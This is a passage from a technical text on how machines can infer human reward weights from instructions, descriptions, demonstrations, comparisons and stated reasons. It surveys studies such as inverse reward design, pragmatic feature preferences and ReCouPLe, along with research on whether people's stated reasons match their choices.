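Sumers and colleagues then tested these learners on messages from people. They recruited 119 participants online, taught them the value of each feature and asked them to act as guides. After the researchers removed those who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 remained, and each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 messages.

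For each tourist, the guide saw one patch and an itinerary with zero, one or three further patches whose contents were unknown, giving horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Guides built an instruction or a description from drop-down menus. Descriptions take more effort to choose because there are far more of them than instructions. To reduce this difference, the researchers removed red, solid and the value 0 from the menus, which left sixteen descriptions. Guides never learned how their tourists fared, so they relied on their own sense of what would help.

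They behaved much as the theory predicts. Most messages were instructions at a horizon of 1 and descriptions at horizons of 2 and 4, and nearly everyone used both. The change was large between horizons 1 and 2 but only just statistically significant between 2 and 4 (p = 0.04).

The researchers gave each message to several learners. They measured each learner's future reward, then let it keep learning by picking mushrooms and observing noisy rewards. Before each pick, the learner draws one weight vector at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, a method called *Thompson sampling*. The message changes the beliefs the learner starts with.

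| Learner | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| no message | – | 12.14 |
| literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| pragmatic, assumes horizon 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| pragmatic, assumes horizon 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All four pragmatic learners beat the literal one. Inferring the horizon gave only 0.01 more future reward than knowing it, and slightly higher regret. The gain in reward is only possible because people didn't follow the model exactly. Even at a horizon of 4, someone giving an instruction is probably thinking about the present patch.

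Most of the reduction in regret came from having a message at all. Taking the message literally reduced regret by 1.91 points over 25 choices, and pragmatic inference with a known horizon reduced it by another 0.81. These reductions depend on how hard it is to learn alone. Sumers and colleagues chose an easy setting with little noise, and they expect advice to help more in a harder one.

They also chose β = 3 for the model of the guide because it worked best on these same messages, which slightly inflates the pragmatic learners' scores. But the learner that inferred the horizon averaged at least 0.85 for every whole-number β from 1 to 10, so the advantage over the literal learner doesn't depend on this choice.

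### Why the gain came from instructions

When Sumers and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of message separately, they found that pragmatic inference raised the future reward of the 1,203 instructions by 0.42 on average and lowered that of the 1,569 descriptions by 0.07.

The pragmatic learner does better because it takes an instruction as a comparison between the named mushroom and the others in the patch, while a literal learner gets very little from the instruction once that mushroom is gone. Literal obedience can even do lasting harm. Of the instructions that people gave, 57% named something other than the spotted green mushroom, usually because that mushroom, the best one, wasn't there. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after its own experience suggests that spotted green ones are worth more, so its regret ends up higher than that of a learner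 that treats the instruction as evidence.

Descriptions lost value because the pragmatic learner's model of the guide was wrong. It assumed a guide who cares only about reward and might exaggerate, but people almost always stated the true weight, so the learner discounted accurate numbers. Judging by these averages, a learner that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any learner in the experiment. Sumers and colleagues suggest the more principled solution of modelling a guide who values truth as well as reward.

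The experiment is a favourable case for pragmatic inference in other ways. Each guide sent a single message, so nobody could correct a misunderstanding. Guide and learner agreed on the meaning of every word. Above all, unlike a traveller who says "I like short flights", the guides didn't have to work out their own preferences. They had passed a quiz on the weights and could look them up at any time.

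### A written reward as a message

A designer who writes a reward for a robot is also sending a message. *Inverse reward design*, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the same inversion to it. The designer takes the place of the teacher, and her written weights w′ take the place of the sentence. The robot assumes that she chose them because they produce good behaviour in the *training environment*, the place she had in mind:

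P(w′ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ′).

Here φ′ is the average amount of each feature that a robot collects if it follows w′ in the training environment, and w is what she really wants. Inverting this gives

P(w | w′) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ′) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards that she could have written.

The written weights affect the inference only through φ′, the behaviour they produce. If two written rewards lead to the same behaviour in training, the robot draws the same conclusions from both. This is also why the posterior for the lava weight stays as wide as the prior. No robot collects lava in a training environment without it, so the true lava weight is always multiplied by zero.

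Z(w) is hard to compute because each possible written reward requires the robot to solve a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of written rewards. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave under w′ in training, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, where β is larger the more it trusts the designer, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

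*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The experiments measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, and the written reward gave that feature an arbitrary weight. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning largely avoided it.

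A more realistic version had no lava feature. The robot received fifty noisy readings from each cell, and the simulated designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Inverse reward design still worked about as well, because rewards that implicitly penalised lava's readings fitted the training environment as well as the designer's did. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference problem, because the labels aren't a linear function of the readings. It had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour in training and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

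The posterior doesn't make the robot cautious by itself. With a linear reward, a robot that maximises expected reward uses only the average weights and ignores how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst-case reward:

best path = the path that maximises min over w of w·φ(path).

Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better. Over a whole path, a single sampled vector has to give every dangerous terrain a low reward, whereas step by step, each terrain only needs a low reward from some vector. The rewards also need a reference point, as they did for the pessimistic learner earlier. The researchers tried setting the starting position's value to zero, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*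 (2023), which builds on this work, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

No human designers took part in these tests, and the simple error model assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, so it would miss a bias that many designers share. The robot also avoids good surprises, like the purple mushroom earlier, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer questions.

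Inverse reward design corresponds to a pragmatic learner in the guide experiment that is given the exact states the teacher was considering. People who speak to a robot rarely say which states they have in mind, so the language version has to infer the horizon.

### When the person isn't teaching

Every pragmatic learner relies on a theory of the teacher. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study learning from demonstrations and argue that relying on such a theory can be riskier than doing without one. A *literal human* acts well, while a *pedagogic human* acts to show the robot what she wants. A *literal robot* assumes the human is literal, and a *pedagogic robot* assumes she is pedagogic.

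Suppose a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and gives a 50% probability to grass being allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees a person walk on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, lowers it to zero, which is a serious mistake if the person was just walking.

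Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. In any game where human and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. The pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so switching to the pedagogic robot can't help. Therefore, a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

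This doesn't yet show that a designer should choose the literal robot. If most people teach, the gain from matching them could outweigh a larger loss on the few who don't. So Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with sixty people. Participants walked through small grids that had a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or worth −2 points. Some participants only collected points for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and they would also earn the learner's points. These participants often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show the learner that those tiles were safe.

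The pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more often than the pedagogic robot, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot used an established model of teaching with parameters chosen to match these participants.

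One reason is that the literal model described 30% of the people in the teaching group better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody identified. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people far better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

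A model that predicts people's signals better can even infer their rewards less well. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible signals. The first signal occurs only under A and the third only under B, so either one identifies the reward. The second occurs under both, but in their data it comes from a person with reward B two times out of three. One model predicts the signals well overall but treats the second signal as equally likely to mean A or B. Another badly underestimates how often people with reward B send the third signal, but correctly treats the second signal as evidence for B. The second model predicts people less well but infers their rewards better, because its mistake is about a signal that only people with reward B send.

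### Testing the reply

Sumers and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a learner can infer the teacher's horizon instead of assuming it. Their experiment supports this, but less strongly than the comparison with the literal learner suggests.

Their literal learner draws no conclusion about the weights from an instruction. Milli and Dragan's literal robot does, assuming only that the person chose well for the present situation. Its closest counterpart in the guide experiment is the pragmatic learner that assumes a horizon of 1. That learner averaged 0.83, compared with 0.91 for the one that assumed a horizon of 4 and 0.94 for the one that inferred the horizon. So assuming a teacher who looks ahead worked better than the supposedly safe choice of a horizon of 1, and inferring the horizon worked better still. However, about two thirds of the tourists had more than one patch to visit.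 If most itineraries had been short, assuming a horizon of 4 might well have done worse than assuming a horizon of 1.

Inferring the horizon works here because people reveal it through the kind of message they choose. A path across a grid gives a much weaker clue, if any. The method also protects the learner only against the error it was built to consider. The guides' honesty departed from the model in a different way, and it made pragmatic inference worse than literal reading on more than half of the messages. Milli and Dragan warn about this kind of failure, though it was mild here, at 0.07 points.

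### Free language about flights

In the flight-booking study *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues let people write in their own words, whereas the guides chose from menus. One player had a secret set of weights for eight features of flights, such as price, carrier and number of stops. The other player was the assistant. In each round they saw three new flights, and the assistant either picked one or asked for a description of the best one. A correct pick added 25 points, a wrong one subtracted 100 and asking subtracted 20. The first player therefore had a reason to write descriptions that would still help in later rounds.

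People wrote 2,568 messages in 813 games. Some named a single flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some described a preference ("anything but american"), and many did a bit of both. The model treats each message as a mixture:

P(u | w, s) = α × P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w).

The first part is the probability that a speaker would use these words to point to the best flight on offer. The second is the probability that she would use them to describe her weights. α measures how *nearsighted* she is, so it works similarly to the horizon.

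Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. A learner that considers only the chosen flight will infer that she probably likes expensive flights. But she mentioned the airline and not the price, so a learner that also considers her words can infer that she may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

The researchers tested the learned weights on 1,000 random sets of three flights, where guessing would pick the best flight a third of the time.

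| Learner | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| uses only which flight the words point to | 52.8% |
| uses only what the words say about the weights | 57.8% |
| uses both | 59.1% |
| knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing else | 60.2% |

Using both words and flight choices was significantly better than using either alone, but the advantage over words alone was small. Words helped most in early rounds, because people begin with the features they care about most. People then tend to repeat themselves, whereas each new choice of flight adds information about all eight features. Modelling how the speaker chooses between possible messages also improved the results. Two versions that instead predicted the weights directly from the words chose the best flight only 53.6% and 52.7% of the time.

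The model used α = 0.5 for every message. Choosing the better of the two sources for each message would have raised its accuracy to 62.9%. The unknown horizon is again the problem, because "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may express a general liking for JetBlue or just identify one flight. The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, so these speakers were unusually clear. As in the guide experiment, they were expressing weights that someone else had given them.

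### Language models as the learner

Modern language models can read such messages without a purpose-built model of the speaker, so more recent work tests whether they draw the right conclusions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the flight task to four features and removes the messages. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the simulated user preferred. The researchers then test it on new sets of flights.

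An ideal Bayesian learner chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and most of the others barely improved after the first round. People improved from 39% to 47%. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the training method that Qiu and colleagues tried is still of interest.

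They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. One version imitated an assistant that always knew the right flight, and the other imitated the Bayesian learner's guesses, including its mistakes. Training on the guesses worked better. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% when trained on guesses and 61% when trained on right answers. No assistant could work out the right answer from the evidence in the first round, so examples that always contain it don't show how to reason from what is known. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products, which the models hadn't trained on.

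*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined how the two kinds of training changed Gemma internally. The model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal learner's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on right answers 69%. When the first model disagreed, it usually favoured the ideal learner's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's weights from the middle layers of both networks. The model trained on right answers had less accurate estimates and didn't make full use of them. Transplanting the other model's estimates into it improved its recommendations but didn't close the whole gap between the two models.

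Adding explicit pragmatic reasoning may no longer help a strong model much when it interprets messages in words. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which one player gives a clue, such as "early winter", for a point on a scale from hot to cold, and the other guesses the point. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people. Adding the Rational Speech Acts equations didn't significantly improve their guesses, though it did improve the clues they gave. *PragReST* (2026) instead trains a model to compare what a speaker said with what she could have said, which shifts its interpretations from the literal meaning towards the intended one.

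Besides interpreting cooperative speakers well, a learner must notice when a speaker chooses her words less carefully. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models built block structures for two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the previous structure when the speaker was Pia, but in only 4 of 12 cases when it was Lisa. After each structure, the models saw what the speaker had wanted, so they could learn the difference between the two.

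In one version, a model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A model that could follow the answer was therefore guaranteed 5 points if it asked. Guessing in the usual way earned 10 points with Pia and lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, so the best policy was to ask Lisa and never Pia. When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, the models gave lower ones for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. But when they could ask questions, they didn't act on that difference. Some asked both speakers too often, and others kept guessing.

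## Asking people which features matter

A pragmatic learner guesses why the guide said what she said, but it could also ask her. Suppose she says she prefers a spotted green mushroom to a striped blue one. As before, this doesn't separate the effect of colour from that of texture. Colour and texture are *attributes*, which are groups of features such that every mushroom has exactly one feature from each group. The learner can ask about values, such as whether green is better than blue and whether spots are better than stripes. Or it can ask for a reason, in this case whether colour or texture mattered more.

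The table shows what a learner with the uniform prior believes after each answer, if the guide never errs.

| What the guide has answered | P(spots beat stripes) | P(striped green beats spotted blue) |
|---|---|---|
| the comparison only | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| the comparison, then "green" and "spots" | 1 | 0.35 |
| the comparison, then "colour mattered more" | 0.29 | 1 |

The value answers show which colour and which texture is better, but not whether green is worth giving up spots for. The reason settles that trade-off but reveals little about texture, because once colour explains the preference, the learner has no more evidence that spots are good than that stripes are.

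A well-chosen comparison could have revealed the same things as the follow-up questions. Asking the guide whether she prefers green to blue is like asking her to compare a solid green mushroom with a solid blue one. If she prefers spotted green to striped blue mainly because of colour, she must also prefer striped green to spotted blue. The follow-up questions are useful because she can answer them without seeing any other mushrooms, and in a valley where only the original two kinds grow, the learner has no others to show her.

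### Asking for the main reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added such a question to comparisons between two ways of driving a car. After choosing one, the person says which feature was most responsible for her preference. This is a *feature query*. The learner models the answer with softmax:

P(names feature f | w) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|).

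People are therefore most likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the options. The formula works for features with positive weights. If a weight is negative, the learner should use the absolute value of w_f, because someone who hates stripes may well name stripes as the feature that matters. In the mushroom example, colour accounts for 4 points of the gap and texture for 2, so with β = 1 the guide names colour 88% of the time.

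Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the learner found the weights faster with feature queries than with comparisons alone, even when the simulated people made mistakes. It did better still when people could reply "I don't know", but worse when it was also given a model of when people would reply this way. In one example, the probability it assigned to the true weights after 40 queries was 0.003 with this model and 0.016 without it, apparently because the model interfered with how the learner chose its questions.

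In a small pilot, people also answered comparisons more reliably when a feature query followed. The fitted β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means that if two options differed in reward by one unit, people would choose the better one 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. The feature query may have made them think harder. But the learner also chose different pairs when it could ask feature queries, favouring pairs that differed in few features, and these may have been easier to judge.

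Ten students trained two simulated cars, one with 20 plain comparisons and one with 20 comparisons followed by feature queries. In new traffic situations, they preferred the second car's driving 74% of the time. Each feature query is an extra question, though, so the second car had up to twice as many answers to learn from. The study doesn't show whether 20 feature queries are more useful than 20 extra comparisons.

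### Marking the features that matter

With thousands of features, just finding out which ones have any weight is valuable. In *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019) consider a program that recommends news articles. The reader rates each article and may highlight words that influenced her rating. Only k of the d possible words matter to her, and the program knows neither k nor which words they are.

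Their algorithm builds on a standard one called OFUL. This keeps an ellipsoid of weight vectors that fit the ratings so far, and picks the article with the highest score under any vector in it. Such optimism is the opposite of the pessimism described earlier. It suits a learner that can afford to try things, because it leads the learner to articles whose reward is still uncertain. The version with feature feedback works as follows:

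1. Show random articles until the reader highlights at least one word.
2. In round t, show a random article with probability 1/√t. Otherwise, let OFUL choose, using only the words highlighted so far.
3. Record the rating and add any newly highlighted words.
4. If there are new words, fit the weights again using all the past ratings.

OFUL's regret over T rounds grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors. (Jin's lower bound was for short menus, whereas here the program chooses from an enormous collection.) The d is the product of two factors of √d. One comes from the size of the ellipsoid, since the true vector can lie further from the estimate when there are more weights. The other comes from the number of directions in which the program has to collect evidence. Once the program has found the k relevant words, it works with k weights instead of d, and both factors shrink to √k. If 50 of 1,000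 words matter, the bound falls by a factor of 20.

To find the relevant words, the program shows about 2√T random articles in T rounds, which adds regret of order √T. The analysis assumes that on a random article, the reader highlights any given relevant word with probability at least p. After N random articles, the chance that she has missed at least one of the k relevant words is at most k(1 − p)^N. With k = 50 and p = 0.1, this falls below 1% after 81 random articles. The program needs about 1,700 rounds to show that many, because random articles become rarer over time. This delay grows as 1/p², so the total regret is of order k√T + 1/p². No algorithm could improve much on the first term, since even a program that knew the relevant words from the start would have regret of order k√T.

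If the reader also highlights k′ irrelevant words, the first term grows only to (k + k′)√T, because the program eventually learns from the ratings that these words have no weight. It is worse if she never highlights a word that matters to her, because the program then ignores that word forever and may keep losing reward.

Oswal and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 4,800 messages from online discussion groups on five topics. In an earlier study, people had highlighted relevant words in 50 such messages, which gave between 30 and 100 words per topic. The researchers simulated the ratings, using either the topic labels or each message's similarity to one chosen at random. With a vocabulary of 500 words, the algorithm had lower regret than OFUL, even though the researchers tuned only OFUL's settings. With the full vocabulary of 47,781 words, it did almost as well as with 500. OFUL couldn't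 run at that size because it would have had to store and update a table of over two billion numbers.

### Swapping what the person leaves out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) combine all three requests in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* and draw conclusions from what a person doesn't mention. Their mushrooms have six attributes (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values, so there are 729 possible mushrooms. They call the attributes "features", but if each value is counted as a yes-or-no feature, there are 18.

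The learner minimises a *joint loss*:

loss = (1 − m) × comparison loss + m × value loss.

The comparison loss is low when the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the two mushrooms' rewards, gives the person's choices a high probability. The value loss works the same way for her answers about single attributes, such as whether she prefers green or blue. Peng and colleagues tried different values of m, and 0.5 worked best.

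The guide also tells the learner which attributes mattered. The learner treats the others as irrelevant, so it creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two mushrooms and keeping the preference label. If the guide prefers spotted green to striped blue because of colour, the learner adds a comparison in which striped green beats spotted blue. The fewer attributes she names, the more comparisons the learner gains. If two mushrooms differ in all six attributes and she names one, the learner can swap some or all of the other five in 31 ways, so one answer gives 32 comparisons. If she names three, it gives 8, and if she names all six, there is nothing to swap.

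The made-up labels are sometimes false. Suppose the guide prefers a spotted red mushroom (+1) to a striped blue one (−3) and mentions only colour. After the texture swap, the learner records that striped red is better than spotted blue. This label is false because both are worth −1, as texture accounted for half of the original gap.

Let C be the part of the gap due to the attributes she named and N the part due to the rest. The original gap is C + N. If the learner swaps all the attributes she didn't name, the gap becomes C − N, so the label stays true only if C is larger than N. Her answer to a feature query would roughly support this condition, since it would suggest that colour mattered at least as much as texture. Under Basu and colleagues' formula, she is equally likely to answer colour or texture here.

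Most of the made-up labels in the mushroom world are true. Of the 36 pairs of mushrooms, 18 differ in both colour and texture, and two of those are ties. If the guide names only colour for the other 16, swapping the textures gives a true label 14 times. Together, though, the labels lead the learner to treat texture as irrelevant. Every comparison now has a partner with the textures swapped and the same colour preferred, so if all the learner's weights start at zero, its texture weights stay there. A learner that gets the colours right but ignores texture averages 1.50 points per patch, compared with 1.75 for full knowledge. Comparisons between mushrooms of the same colour would correct this, because the guide would have to name texture.

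### Irrelevant here or irrelevant in general

When asked which features mattered in her choice between two mushrooms, a person may leave out texture because it never matters to her, because both mushrooms had the same texture, or because colour mattered more. In the last two cases, texture still has a nonzero weight and could decide her next choice.

Peng and colleagues distinguish two versions of their method. The bolder version assumes that an unmentioned attribute is irrelevant in general, and fills in every possible value for it. If the guide prefers solid green to solid red because of colour, it also labels striped green as better than spotted red, although both are worth 1. The cautious version assumes only that the attribute was irrelevant in this comparison, so it swaps only the values the two mushrooms had. Here both were solid, so it adds no new comparisons. Peng and colleagues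 use the cautious version, but the spotted red example shows that this version can produce false labels too.

Economists who use surveys to study choices face the same ambiguity. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, a study of surveys about health, notes that respondents may ignore an attribute because they don't care about it or because they are simplifying a difficult task. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, add that many respondents who seem to ignore an attribute may actually give it a small weight. The usual statistical models put each respondent into one of two groups, one with a weight of exactly zero and the other with a single estimated weight, so a person with a small weight can end up in the zero group. When Hess and colleagues allowed weights to vary more freely, the estimated share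 of people who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

### What the tests of swapping show

Peng and colleagues first simulated people whose reward depended on one, three or all six attributes. They compared four learners: one with only comparisons, one that also had value answers, one that also made swaps, and one that did both. In all three settings, the learner that did both needed the fewest comparisons to identify the best mushrooms, and the learner with only comparisons needed the most. The advantage was largest when only one attribute mattered. Swapping should help most in that case, since there is nothing to swap when all six attributes matter.

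The simulated people named every attribute with a weight and no others, so any attribute they left out was irrelevant in general, and no swap could produce a false label. The simulations therefore show how much a learner can gain from complete reasons, but not how much incomplete reasons would harm learning.

The flight data are a harder test. Peng and colleagues took 20 sets of weights from the flight-booking study, with people's written descriptions of them, and had GPT-4 list the features each description mentioned. People often left features out, and one person wrote only about the length and number of stops, although there were eight features. If the five possible values for each weight were equally likely, more than six of the eight weights would typically differ from zero. Many of the swaps must therefore have relied on false assumptions, yet the full method still learned faster than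 comparisons alone. The full method also used value answers, so it isn't clear how much the swaps contributed.

Thirty-six people, in three groups of 12, answered questions about mushrooms. The first group gave only comparisons, the second also gave value answers, and the third gave comparisons, value answers and descriptions. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few attributes mattered.

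The second group took longer than the first (p = 0.03), was more frustrated (p = 0.01) and found it harder to describe its preferences (p = 0.02). The third group didn't differ significantly from the first on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a natural way to give feedback and add little effort. But the third group oddly reported less trouble than the second, though it had at least as much to do. With 12 people per group, chance could explain the pattern, and a real difference in effort could easily go undetected.

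### Projecting the reward onto a reason

The learner can swap attributes only if it has a list of them, which a robot's camera image doesn't provide. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that uses free-form reasons instead. The reward is still w·φ(a), but a neural network computes φ(a) from the robot's observations and movements. The weights w come from a language model's encoding of the task, such as "pick up the larger cube", and stay fixed while the network is trained.

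The language model also turns the stated reason into a vector e. ReCouPLe splits φ(a) into a part that points along e and a part perpendicular to it:

φ∥ = (φ·e / e·e) e, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into w·φ∥ and w·φ⊥. Training then pushes the first part to explain the person's choice by itself, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A second term limits what the rest of the reward can contribute. In the *equality* version, it pushes w·φ⊥ to be the same for both options. In the *inequality* version, it only pushes the gap along the reason to be larger than the gap in the rest. (A third term prevents the part along the reason from taking over the whole reward.)

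The guide didn't mention texture, and these two versions correspond to the two ways of interpreting that. The equality version assumes texture is irrelevant in this comparison, which is false for spotted red against striped blue. The inequality version assumes only that C is larger than N, which is a weaker assumption.

In the first set of tests, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, which made colour a spurious feature. The researchers then swapped the colours. In a second set, the learner trained on three tasks, including pushing a puck around a wall, and then judged attempts at a new one, lifting a puck and placing it on a target. The table shows how often each learner gave the better attempt the higher reward, compared with 50% for guessing.

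| Learner | Pick up cube, colours swapped | Place cube, colours swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons only | 60% | 82% | 55% |
| comparisons and a separate score for the reason | 62% | 80% | 55% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82% | 94% | 66% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63% | 81% | 63% |

Before the colours were swapped, every learner scored at least 94% on the cube tasks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The equality version did best on the cube tasks, as expected when size is the only reason for every preference. On the new task, 66% accuracy is better than 55% but still not very high, and the test had only 100 comparisons.

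When the researchers trained on four cube tasks instead of two, the equality version had almost no advantage over comparisons only, averaging 88% against 86% with swapped colours. But when the learners worked from camera images, the averages were 98.5% and 70.5%. Reasons seem to help most when the spurious feature is easier for the network to learn than the real one.

Giving the learner a reason isn't enough by itself. The second learner in the table, which Hwang and colleagues adapted from Peng and colleagues' method, learned to score attempts on the stated reason but could still base its reward on colour. When the researchers removed ReCouPLe's limit on the rest of the reward, its average accuracy on the two cube tasks with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%. The learner doesn't need a reason for every comparison, though. With reasons for only a quarter of them, the equality version still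 scored 78% on picking up the cube.

The researchers generated all of these reasons instead of collecting them from people. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In the other tasks, they sampled it by softmax from the features that had contributed most to the true reward, similar to the answer model of Basu and colleagues. Every reason therefore referred to a feature that affected the true reward.

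Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons from human annotators as tags, such as "safe clearance", on 350 comparisons of a robot's paths. Their network learns to predict both the preferred path and the tags. The robot reached its goal safely in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained without human feedback. That difference reflects the combined effect of the preferences and tags, so it doesn't show how much the tags added.

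### Whether stated reasons match choices

All of these methods assume that people know why they chose something. Psychologists have doubted this since a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). People chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. People noticed only 13% of these switches at the time.

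Wu repeated the second experiment with the kind of comparison used to train language models. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which contained factual errors, for being specific and accurate.

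A learner that treated such a reason as accurate would infer that the person values something about the response she rejected. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason by looking at the response in front of them, without remembering why they made their choice. It doesn't show that ordinary reasons are wrong 91% of the time, because companies that collect feedback don't normally switch the responses. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

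People report what matters to them much more accurately when they choose between options with clearly listed attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes in a table, and then report how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the weights each person reported. The average correlation per person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted 0.44.

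About half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding such participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person, who earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own reasons that others can't infer from their choices.

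These were favourable conditions. The table named every attribute, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted it. A learner can't easily tell whose reasons to trust. Still, the mushroom and flight tasks are much closer to these tables than to a comparison of two unfamiliar texts, so reasons should be more reliable there. (In the mushroom study of Peng and colleagues, participants didn't even need to know their own minds, because the researchers gave them the weights.)

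Morris and colleagues also avoided the problem with swapping by having participants rate every attribute on a 100-point scale, so someone who cared a little about texture could say so. In a free description, she would probably have mentioned only colour, and the learner would have given texture a weight of zero. But rating every attribute takes more effort and is impractical for a vocabulary of 47,781 words.

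Even a careful rating covers only the attributes on the list. If a form had asked the stocking buyers to rate colour, knit and softness, they could have filled it in easily, but the learner could not have discovered that their choices depended on position.

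## Correlated features, missing features and optimisation

In the stocking experiment, a learner would have missed position, a feature that mattered. A learner can also record a *spurious feature*, which has no effect on the person's reward but is correlated with the options she prefers. In both cases, the learned reward predicts her answers well while the pattern holds, but can lead to bad choices when it doesn't. Searching hard for the highest-scoring option makes this worse, because the search tends to find cases where the learned reward is wrong.

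### Credit for the wrong feature

Suppose the tourist also records how sunny each mushroom's spot is, on a scale from 0 (deep shade) to 3 (full sun). The guide doesn't care about sun, but in the training patches the green mushrooms grow in full sun and the red ones in deep shade. The learner infers from many comparisons that solid green is worth 2 points more than solid red. Colour and sun always vary together in these patches, so the span condition fails and the comparisons don't determine how much each contributes.

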